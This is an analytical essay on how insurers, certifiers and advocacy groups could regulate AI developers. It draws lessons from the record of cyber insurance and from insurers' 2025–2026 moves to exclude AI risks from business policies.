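# Private regulation of AI: insurance, certification and advocacy, and the conditions they need

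## What private regulation is and how it can change a developer's behaviour

Private regulation is the shaping of a company's conduct by bodies other than government, mainly insurers, certifiers, rating organisations and advocacy groups. An insurer that won't cover a warehouse until the owner fits sprinklers is regulating that warehouse, whether or not the building code requires them. Fire insurers encouraged brick construction in eighteenth-century Philadelphia as the city grew tenfold, and property insurers later funded standards and certificates for electrical equipment. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) presents both as precedents for AI. In AI, the relevant companies are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and deployers, which use or sell products built on a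 model, whether or not they trained it.

Private regulation sits between government rules and a developer's own safety policy. Somebody outside the company sets the terms or judges whether the company has met them, and controls something the company wants, such as insurance cover. The company can refuse an insurer's terms and go without cover or look for another insurer, but it cannot refuse a government rule, which is backed by courts and fines. A developer has more freedom under its own safety policy, because it writes the policy, decides whether it has complied, and can rewrite the policy when a competitor pulls ahead. These categories can overlap. Governments sometimes make insurance compulsory, and some reformers want "regulatory markets", in which the state would license private regulators and require companies to hire one.

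### Price, access and reputation

Insurers take over the risk of a loss in return for a premium, so a careless client costs them money. Certifiers audit a company or system, which means examining it from outside against stated criteria, and then formally vouch that it meets the standard. The company usually requests and pays for this. Raters publish grades whether or not the company wants one. Advocacy groups publicise conduct they object to and try to turn customers, staff, investors or voters against it. None of these groups can fine anyone, so they all work through some mix of price, access and reputation.

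The natural way for an insurer to change a client's behaviour is through the premium. American car insurers, for example, have often taken 20% off the premium of drivers who fit Lojack, a transmitter for tracing stolen cars. *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue, makes the modern case for insurers as regulators. A condensed version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares such premiums to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. A government agency has to decide whether everyone must take a given precaution, whereas an insurer can set a premium for each level of care and let clients choose. Those who can take the precaution cheaply do so, and the rest pay for the extra risk.

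Insurers can also change behaviour more bluntly, by acting as gatekeepers to an activity. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) gives several examples. Most Americans cannot buy a house without a mortgage, and lenders will not give them one without home insurance. In most states they cannot legally drive without liability cover, and they cannot easily practise law, medicine or engineering without it. AI developers already face a version of this, since general liability and cyber policies are practically a precondition for selling to large companies, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). A certificate has the same effect once enough buyers refuse to sign a contract without one.

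Cars are again the standard example for reputation. American motor insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and publishes ratings that are often stricter than the government's. According to the Cato Institute article, those ratings have steered buyers towards safer cars and manufacturers towards better designs. A rater can have this effect without a contract with the manufacturer, as long as it has an audience that cares about the results. Advocacy groups also need such an audience, though when a campaign persuades a large customer to leave, the company loses access to that customer as well as some of its reputation.

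### Liability, underwriting and how incentives go wrong

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under a negligence rule, a company owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care, from the American judge Learned Hand, is that a company should take a precaution whenever it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Trout notes that in practice courts mostly compare the company's behaviour with the best practice of its industry. Under strict liability, the company pays no matter how careful it was.

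Liability insurance pays the damages a company owes to others. Before selling a policy, an insurer underwrites the risk, which means assessing it to decide whether to accept it and at what price. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that make a risk acceptable, including that losses are random and that someone can estimate their likelihood and size. The contract then sets what the policy covers, what triggers payment, and which kinds of loss it excludes. Besides pricing, underwriting and contract design, Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* identifies four other ways insurers regulate: managing claims, helping clients prevent losses, conducting research and education, and dealing with public regulators.

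Insurance also creates two problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard means that clients have less incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers counter it by setting deductibles (the client pays the first part of any loss), carrying out inspections, and refusing claims from clients who broke the terms of the policy. Adverse selection can occur when everyone pays the same premium. Safe clients overpay and leave, and the insurer keeps the dangerous ones. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds adverse selection in insurance for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. At a flat premium, customers who used agents for document processing and web automation subsidised those who used them for financial operations by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and then left the pool.

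Even without insurance, a company may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages it may owe. Bankruptcy caps what it can lose, so it has too little reason to prevent accidents that would cost more than it owns.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $100bn, which is an expected loss of $1bn a year. A precaution costing $200m a year would halve the chance and so cut the expected loss to $500m. If the developer is strictly liable for the harm, whether it takes the precaution depends on how much of the loss it would actually have to pay.

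| Whose costs | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | Expected yearly cost with it | Gain to set against the $200m | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1bn | $500m | $500m | Yes |
| Uninsured firm that can lose only $10bn | $100m | $50m | $50m | No |
| Firm with full insurance, flat premium | $1bn | $1bn | $0 | No |
| Firm with full insurance, premium that tracks care | $1bn | $500m | $500m | Yes |

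The uninsured firm acts rationally in skipping the precaution, because it would spend $200m to save itself $50m. Insurance at a flat premium removes even that $50m saving, since the firm's premium stays the same whatever it does. Once the insurer can observe the precaution and halve the premium for it, the firm's calculation gives the same result as society's.

The firm would not buy the policy in the last row voluntarily, because it would be paying at least $500m a year to shed a risk that costs it $100m. This is why economists who worry about judgment-proof companies tend to favour compulsory insurance. Nobody could sell the policy either. Trout puts the most commercial cover that one company can assemble at about $20bn. Even if a policy of that size paid first and the firm's own $10bn covered losses beyond it, the insurers and the firm would together have only $30bn at stake. Halving the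 risk would be worth $150m to them, which is less than the precaution costs. On these numbers, the precaution pays for itself only if whoever bears the losses has at least $40bn at stake.

The insurer must also be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. It can inspect developers itself or rely on a certifier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) urges insurers to reward clients who adopt any robust standard for the safety, security and reliability of AI agents. If the insurer can't judge how careful a developer is, it can still base the premium on the company's size, sector and scale of deployment. Such a premium gives the developer no reason to take more care with each deployment, but Trout points out that it makes each further deployment more expensive and so helps slow the industry's race.

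To see how many frontier developers resemble the firm with $10bn to lose, Trout asked which of them a sudden $20bn liability would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would survive, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Several start-ups plausibly would not, based on their finances in mid-2025, which have been changing fast. Trout concluded, with some surprise, that judgment-proofness is less of a problem for the industry's incentives than the race for market share, safety research that rivals can copy for free, a reputation that all developers share, and overconfident founders. But Trout chose $20bn because insurers could cover most of it. The test does not show how companies, even the richest, would weigh a disaster several times that size.

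### The dispute over "regulation by insurance"

Insurers try to influence their clients, but people disagree about whether insurance leaves the world safer than it would be without it.

Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers are often effective regulators of safety. They argue that insurers have better data than agencies or courts and, unlike agencies, lose money when they misread it. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it of policyholders and charge lower premiums than its rivals. Once it has sold a policy, it saves money on every accident it prevents. Insurers also turn vague legal duties into usable instructions. A manufacturer has little idea what "reasonable care" requires until a court rules on a particular case, but its insurer will send someone to review the product design, quality controls and warning labels. Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that insurers' incentives sometimes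 differ from society's and that the profit motive doesn't solve every problem.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz answered them in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argue that much of what looks like regulation only offsets harm that the insurance itself caused. A deductible, for instance, is better described as a lack of insurance for the first part of the loss. They also doubt that competing insurers have much reason to go further. As Trout relays the point, if an insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival may offer that client a lower premium the following year.

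In the worked example, either position can be right, depending on how much the firm can lose. An uninsured firm that can lose $50bn instead of $10bn gains $250m by taking the precaution, so it does. Full cover at a flat premium makes it stop, and a premium tied to its care makes it start again, which leaves everyone exactly as safe as they were without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz are therefore right about this firm. Ben-Shahar and Logue are right about the firm that can lose only $10bn, because it would never take the precaution uninsured but does so when its premium is tied to its care.

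Trout generalises the comparison. The net regulatory effect of insurance is the harm prevented by the insurer minus the harm added by moral hazard. Trout starts from an ideal world in which liability makes everyone take the efficient amount of care, then adds the distortions that push real companies away from that level, such as judgment-proofness, competition, the hope of a government bailout or overconfidence. These distortions determine how much insurance could improve matters, and without them it can only do damage. How much of that improvement is achieved depends on the moral hazard that the cover creates and the insurer's efforts against it. If the hazard outweighs those efforts, insurance makes things worse. Trout favours compulsory catastrophe insurance for frontier developers and now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers to price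 and cover AI risk, though the company did not fund the research.

The framework predicts that insurers should add little where the victims are a company's own customers, because customers who get hurt stop buying. They should add more where strangers bear the harm, and most where the accident is also rare and enormous, since companies' own judgement is worst there. Studies of pollution insurance roughly fit these predictions. Trout reports that insurance for frequent, minor pollution seems to have reduced harm only weakly at best and sometimes to have increased it, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced it. Studies of motor insurance have also found both effects. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount;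 these drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. These two findings differ in much the same way as the last two rows of the table. However, the motor evidence is weaker support for AI insurance than it looks, because no insurer has a record of AI accidents comparable to a motor insurer's record of past accidents.

One objection is that insurers need risk to have something to sell. Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that they have incentives to work together to keep harm high, for example through lobbying. Other scholars dispute this, and it is hard to reconcile with motor insurers' long campaign for compulsory airbags. The objection does explain why an insurer's interest in safety is strongest after it has sold the policy at a fixed price.

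### Why insurance needs liability

The figures in the table's insurance rows all depend on the developer having to pay for the accident. Without that liability, the expected claims and the premium fall to zero, so a precaution can no longer reduce them. Weil and Arnold (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, made this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which had treated insurance as a way to make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. They argued that a company without liability has no reason to insure against harm to others, and that forcing it to buy a policy does not help, because the price of a policy that will never pay out cannot reflect risk. For the same reason, they were wary of safe harbours, which give legal protection to a company that has met a stated standard. If the standard requires only transparency and outside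 verification, the company loses much of its reason to take any precaution that the standard leaves out.

If the developer does not bear a loss, someone else does, and that person may also be insured. But victims' insurers make poor regulators of the companies that harm their clients. According to the Cato Institute article, health and life insurers generally do not know which products their policyholders use and do not charge more for the dangerous ones. A manufacturer's liability insurer, by contrast, asks mainly about the manufacturer's products and how dangerous they are.

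Certifiers also benefit from clear liability. It is often uncertain now whether the developer, the deployer or an insurer whose policy never mentioned AI would bear a loss caused by AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that settling this would give deployers a financial reason to prefer audited models, which would give developers a reason to seek audits.

The form of liability matters too, because an insurer loses money when its client is held liable, and a client can reduce its liability without reducing the harm it causes. Trout cites the example of insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims, and who have mostly coached them in how to avoid lawsuits, with less attention to how they treat their staff. Negligence rules leave more room for this than strict liability does, since a client can always argue that it was careful enough. They can also weaken the demand for better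 precautions. By Hand's test, a developer that skipped the $200m precaution was plainly negligent. But if no other developer takes it either, a court that looks to industry practice may well find that none of them was negligent. An insurer that covers the whole industry then has a reason not to pay for research that would raise the standard.

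## Cyber insurance: what insurers did and did not achieve as regulators

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI, because insurers had to judge a fast-changing software risk with little past data. A policy usually covers a company's own losses from an attack, such as lost business and the cost of restoring data, and its liability to people whose data the attackers stole.

People hoped from the start that cyber insurance would make computers safer. According to getAbstract, a book-summary service, an AIG policy in 1997 gave a 25% discount to companies with a certificate from the National Computer Security Association. The market grew after 2002, when California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data, and those people began to sue. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), by Schwarcz, one of the critics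 of regulation by insurance, and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, recounts that in 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to clients who adopted them. They also expected insurers to keep up with attackers by revising policies every year, while a regulator might take years to pass a rule.

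### Questionnaires and cheap cover

Insurers mostly assessed clients by questionnaire. They asked whether a company encrypted its data, updated its software and had a plan for responding to an attack. They also asked about multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

Clients' answers about their security often had little effect on the price. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined how insurers set premiums. According to the passage that security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many policies used a flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted the rate for the client's revenue or assets, industry and amount of cover. Only the more sophisticated policies also took account of the security measures that clients reported.

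Insurers had a practical reason not to check clients' security more closely. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models when an insurer should audit clients who can exaggerate their security to get a discount. Its figures, based on a dataset of 12,000 cyber incidents, put an information company's chance of a data breach at 1.5% a year and the median loss at $170,000. Multiplying the two gives about $2,550 a year. The average annual loss would be higher, because a few breaches are enormous, but an insurer collecting premiums on that scale can't afford to send an expert to every client.

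*Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025), by the law professor and sociologist Shauhin Talesh, gives the most detailed account of how the market worked in practice. Talesh interviewed 70 people in and around the industry and attended eight of its conferences between 2016 and 2022. Insurers marketed services for preventing attacks, but several people who bought insurance for companies estimated that fewer than 10% of clients used them. Talesh did not measure take-up. Some clients feared that the insurer would use what it learned against them when they made a claim. Others thought the services were poor, which a forensic expert attributed to the size of premiums, since a $20,000 premium cannot pay for $120,000 worth of security.

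Competition made insurers even less demanding. One broker told Talesh that whenever a new insurer entered the market, prices fell and existing insurers dropped another question from their forms. Insurers rarely checked a smaller client's answers until the client made a claim, when they could refuse to pay if an answer had been false. After finding that a colleague had wrongly answered "yes" to some questions, one security chief changed the answers to "no" and warned the finance chief to expect a higher premium. The insurer renewed the policy at a lower price without asking about the changes.

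Clients did use the help that insurers offered after a breach, especially the lawyers and forensic investigators. That help could limit the damage and the client's liability, but it came too late to prevent the attack.

### Ransomware and the turn to stricter terms

Insurers became stricter after a surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The attacks raised insurers' loss ratios, which measure claims as a percentage of premiums. The average ratio for the 20 largest American cyber insurers rose from 44.6% in 2019 to 66.9% in 2020, according to the *Cyber Supplement 2020 Report* (2021) by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators. The highest ratio among the 20 was 114.1%. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many clients' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits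 of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

The table's figures for premiums and policies up to 2024 come from the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), and those for 2025 come from Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). The loss ratio for 2020 covers the 20 largest insurers. The two figures for 2022 are for policies sold separately and policies sold in a package.

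| Year | US cyber premiums | Change | Policies at US-based insurers | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.1bn | +21% | 4.0m | 67% |
| 2021 | $6.5bn | +61% | 3.7m | 66% |
| 2022 | $9.7bn | +48% | 3.9m | 43% and 48% |
| 2023 | $9.8bn | +2% | 4.4m | below 49% |
| 2024 | $9.1bn | −7% | 4.4m | 49% |
| 2025 | $9.5bn | +3% | 5.8m | 53% |

AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, credited the 2022 recovery to higher prices, tighter underwriting and fewer ransomware attacks, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Best's Market Segment Report*. Higher prices alone could account for nearly all of it. At US-based insurers, the average premium per policy rose by 44%, from about $1,290 in 2021 to $1,860 in 2022. If claim costs per policy had stayed the same, the loss ratio would still have fallen from 66% to 46%. This rough calculation ignores changes in what the policies covered, but it means the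 recovery is poor evidence that clients became safer.

Still, companies wanted cover badly enough to pay these prices, which gave insurers more power to set conditions. Many insurers came to require MFA, along with basics such as encryption and firewalls. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' anxiety about cyber risk with making MFA standard across industry, and treats this as a hopeful precedent for AI. The MFA requirement is the best reply to the pessimists, because insurers did impose a precaution once losses became large and they could name a specific one. But software companies and regulators were also pushing MFA, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed to its spread.

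### Did the required controls work?

MFA is easier to check than most precautions, but a yes-or-no question can still miss a lot. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of a company that uses MFA but forgets to turn it on for some older accounts.

It is also hard to find out whether clients with MFA made fewer claims, because insurers often do not know which defences a client had in place when it was attacked. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, this is partly because the lawyers whom insurers supply to oversee investigations sometimes prefer to keep such details out of the record, in case someone suing the client obtains them.

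Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) draws on a much larger pool of claims than earlier researchers had. It covers 69,683 American claims for incidents between 2019 and October 2025, supplied by CyberAcuView, an organisation that big insurers founded to share claims data. But it also cannot show whether a precaution made a claim less likely, because the dataset contains only clients who claimed. Researchers would need to know which precautions were taken by clients who did not claim as well.

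The study does suggest that companies have become better at coping with ransomware. Extortion payments fell from 25% of known losses in 2021 to 15% in 2024. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports a similar trend, though from a tiny sample. The security company GuidePoint handled 29 ransom negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, and 21% of those clients paid, down from 50% a year earlier. Better backups and better negotiators may each explain part of this.

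Attacks have not become rarer or cheaper, though. GuidePoint counted a record 2,760 ransomware victims in the same quarter. In Verizon's data, the median cost of an incident that led to a payout rose by 80% between 2019 and 2024, from about $60,000 to $110,000, while consumer prices rose by 23%.

Attackers have also found ways around MFA. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* describes criminals who pose as employees and persuade a company's help desk to register a new device for the second proof of identity. Other attackers exploit flaws in software, which MFA does little to prevent. In Verizon's 2026 survey of breaches, these flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the survey's 19 years, accounting for 31% of breaches (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). Hinton reports an estimate by the security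 company CrowdStrike that the average time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours. An insurer that revises its terms once a year is also slow compared with these attackers.

### Losses are rising again

By early 2026, American cyber insurance prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row, even though insurers were paying out more. They received 56,323 claims in 2025, 20% more than the year before, and the loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53%. Claims rose partly because there were more policies, many of them small additions to other business insurance. But for policies that provide a company's main cyber cover, the loss ratio rose by about eight points, to 57%.

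Chubb, the largest American cyber insurer in 2025, reported that claims per 100 policies fell from 15 to 10 among clients with revenue of at least $1bn, but the average claim doubled from $2.2m to $4.4m. The cost of claims per policy therefore rose from about $330,000 to $440,000. Among small and midsize clients, the average claim fell from $215,000 to $142,000.

A loss ratio of 53% is not a crisis, but the change in how insurers respond to losses matters more for regulation. In 2020, the ransomware surge led to an "immediate increase in pricing", an AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News, but this time prices have kept falling as losses rise. An insurer that is cutting prices to keep a client is in a weak position to demand better security, so the power insurers gained in 2021 may have been temporary.

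### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on insurance for AI

In August 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff published a paper arguing that AI would go the same way, followed by two shorter essays.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that if legislators make AI developers liable for more of the harm they cause, developers will buy insurance, and much of the effect on safety will then depend on how insurers price it. They expect insurers to set premiums by a company's size and industry, as they did for cyber insurance. This would be enough to keep insurers solvent, but developers would also learn that spending on safety does not lower their premiums.

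They doubt that insurers could do better with AI, because companies have strong incentives to hide AI failures and what insurers learn about one generation of models may not apply to the next. Most insurers also lack the expertise to inspect an AI system, and clients can move to a rival that asks fewer questions. Even a thorough inspector would struggle to know what to require, since experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as testing and audits.

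Insurers might then focus on reducing their clients' liability. In cyber insurance, they brought in lawyers early after a breach so that the investigation's findings would be harder to use in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar behaviour in AI, perhaps with symbolic safeguards to impress judges and regulators.

They therefore want governments to require companies to report AI incidents and to carry out tests and audits before harm occurs. They regret that the United States waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, after years of hoping that insurers would collect the data.

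The record on data supports them only in part. Competing insurers pool their claims data through CyberAcuView, which gives members access only if they contribute. But the shared data starts in 2019, more than 20 years after the AIG policy, and insurers can share only what clients report to them.

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument about safeguards also applies to government. If nobody knows which precautions make AI safe, a government agency does not know either, and a bad rule could be harder to reverse than a bad insurance condition. They acknowledge that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers. Their case for government is strongest on reporting, because a government can compel companies to disclose incidents, while an insurer can only ask its own clients.

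### Were insurers really bad at pricing cyber risk?

Trout disputes one part of this story, that insurers were bad at pricing cyber risk. Insurers typically aim for a loss ratio of 40% to 60%, and except in 2020 and 2021 they have generally stayed within or below that range. Trout notes that the ratio was only 32.4% in 2017, when the NotPetya cyberattack spread around the world and cost insurers about $3bn. Premiums also did not rise much after July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers worldwide and cost insurers between $400m and $1.5bn. Trout concludes that insurers had successfully allowed for such disasters.

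NotPetya is weaker evidence than it looks, because the low loss ratio partly reflects cyber insurers' luck in where the losses fell. Even in 2019, US-based insurers collected only $2.25bn in cyber premiums. A loss ratio of 32.4% on that amount would mean about $730m in claims, so most of the $3bn must have fallen on foreign insurers or on other kinds of policy. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4bn under its property insurance.

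Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when staff started working from home and IT departments were unprepared. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020. The loss ratios support Trout on timing, since the large insurers' ratio was an ordinary 44.6% in 2019. But Trout's explanation does not make insurers look like effective regulators, because an insurer that was monitoring its clients' security would have noticed that their employees had started logging in from home.

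Trout concedes that getting the total right is little evidence that insurers charge each client the right price. The effect on safety depends on the price each client pays, as the flat-premium row of the worked example showed, and an insurer can make a steady profit even if those prices are wrong.

Insurers' profits also depend on what they refuse to cover. A 2023 estimate puts the insured cost of a 1-in-250-year cyber disaster in the United States at $30bn, about three times the country's annual cyber premiums. To limit such losses, insurers cap payouts and exclude events such as attacks by foreign states, so their record is little evidence of whether they could price a catastrophe.

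### What carries over to AI

Correlated losses are almost the same problem for AI insurers as for cyber insurers. A cyber insurer cannot spread its risk simply by choosing clients in different countries and industries, because they all rely on the same few suppliers. Three companies provide over 60% of the world's cloud computing, and each had a significant outage in 2025. In Verizon's data, incidents involving widely used software made up only 2% of claims, but the costliest 2.5% of them exceeded $100m each. Businesses that build on the same few AI models share a similar exposure.

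AI failures may be even harder to observe than cyber attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved. AI losses could also be spread across many kinds of insurance, as NotPetya's were, which would make it harder for any one insurer to build expertise. Insurers are already trying to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of their requests to do so, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

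Some AI risks should be easier to insure than cyber attacks. Nearly all cyber incidents involve an adversary who adapts to new defences, whereas many AI failures are accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers could build reliable models of self-driving car crashes, which happen often enough to provide data and are hard to hide.

A bigger difference between cyber and frontier AI is who gets hurt. In Verizon's data, only 6.4% of claims included known losses from liability to others. This is probably an undercount, since lawsuits take years. AM Best says such claims are rising by 30%, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). But a company hit by ransomware mainly suffers the loss itself, so it already has a strong reason to protect its computers. Under Trout's framework, insurers therefore had less to add in cyber than they would where a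 frontier developer's model could badly hurt strangers. This makes their disappointing record in cyber weaker evidence about that case.

Insurers could also afford to inspect a frontier developer much more closely than a small company buying cyber cover. At the 1% yearly risk in the worked example, $20bn of cover for a frontier developer would cost at least $200m a year, or 10,000 times the $20,000 premium that Talesh's forensic expert described. That would pay for a permanent team of inspectors, though they would have few past accidents to learn from and would have to rely on engineering judgement about which precautions matter. Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction is most convincing for small deployers buying AI cover. They are in much the same position as small companies buying cyber cover, with premiums too low to pay for a serious inspection and several insurers competing for their business.

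## Insurers' withdrawal from AI risks, 2025–2026

Until recently, a business that harmed someone by using AI could usually claim on its ordinary insurance. Insurers had written those policies before generative AI became common and had not excluded it. Lawyers call this "silent" cover. If a policy pays for defamation, for example, it pays whether an employee or a chatbot wrote the statement. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) compares this with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They excluded those losses and sold cyber policies separately, and they have begun to do the same with AI.

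Silent cover does nothing for safety. An insurer that never asks about AI can't charge more for careless use of it, so the client is in the same position as the fully insured firm with a flat premium in the worked example. The client also can't be sure of being covered until it makes a claim. A September 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of what has happened since. It cites a July 2026 estimate by a group of insurers and AI researchers that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still silent.

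### What the exclusions remove

Most American insurers build their general liability policies from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional clauses on generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's paraphrase of them.

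| Form | Cover it removes for harm "arising out of" generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage caused by the client's products or finished work |

CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The exclusion can apply even if the AI didn't directly cause the harm. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the AI's output contributes to a later injury, the insurer may be able to refuse the claim.

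It is unclear exactly what the definition covers. Lyons illustrates the danger of AI with a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective products. A court might have to decide whether a system that only accepts or rejects products creates "responses".

Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Allen points out that a claimant's lawyer could therefore make the defendant lose its cover just by alleging that AI was involved. Other insurers cover AI-related claims but cap payouts at a small fraction of the policy's limit. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

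### How far exclusions have spread

By April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed with state regulators to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents. Allen counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions, and regulators have approved most of the requests.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the most precise figure, 2,369 exclusion records in force by mid-2026. These are records of filings in 49 states, though a later headline described them as "thousands" of policies. If each form counts once per state, an insurer that files all three forms in all 49 states creates 147 records, and 16 such insurers would account for almost all of the total.

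A filing doesn't oblige an insurer to use the exclusion either. AIG said in November 2025 that it had "no plans" to use its own, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expects insurers to start using the exclusions they have filed soon. By autumn the trade press was treating adoption as under way. Recamara (2026) reported in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that brokers were urging clients to check their cover, and Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that most clients hadn't done so. But nobody has published a count of the policies that now exclude AI.

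Another figure makes the withdrawal look larger than it is. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Allen uses this comparison to illustrate the withdrawal, but many of the exclusions probably have little to do with AI. A policy covering employment disputes, for example, wouldn't pay for a patent dispute even if no AI were involved. The comparison also predates the ISO forms. It lists cover for injury and property damage as still available under general liability policies, and CG 40 47 removes that cover.

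### Why insurers are pulling out

Insurers price a risk from past claims, and AI has produced few. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, on the "very limited claim activity to date". Growing litigation suggests that more claims may follow. The cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, a company that sells AI cover, though the count started from a very low base.

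Allen adds that nobody can estimate the size of a typical AI loss. He says the same failure, a system confidently producing false content, cost Air Canada C$812 and Anthropic $1.5bn. These examples don't support his point, because Anthropic's payment settled claims about pirated books in its training data, not false output. Another of his examples, a $25m loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a fraud committed with faked video of its executives. "AI losses" covers several quite different risks, and insurers may be able to price some of them well before others.

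A more serious obstacle is correlated loss. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1m loss. It expects to pay $10m a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20m. If the businesses all rely on one model and all have losses at once, it still expects to pay $10m, but it has a 1% chance each year of paying $1bn. The fair premium is the same, but the insurer needs much more capital. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

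Insurers also can't measure their exposure to AI. A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in the London insurance market found that insurers often could not tell whether a client used AI in its ordinary business. Such insurers cannot know how many of their clients depend on the same model. Even knowing which model a client uses may not help much, since some developers restrict access to their most capable systems. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

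Some in the industry doubt that exclusion is the right response. Doyle warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Nick Studer, his colleague at Marsh, argued that AI often just causes familiar losses in a new way, and that insurers won't be able to separate it from the other causes. Marsh is paid to find cover for clients, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad. Still, Studer's argument gets stronger as companies put AI into more of their ordinary software.

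### What cover OpenAI and Anthropic have

OpenAI and Anthropic have some insurance, but not much compared with what they might owe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the report gave conflicting figures, so $300m is best treated as an upper limit. Even that is 1.5% of the $20bn that Trout thought a single company could assemble.

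With so little at stake, insurers have almost no financial reason to prevent a catastrophe. At the worked example's 1% yearly risk, an insurer that would pay at most $300m expects to lose $3m a year. Taking the $200m precaution would reduce that expected loss by $1.5m.

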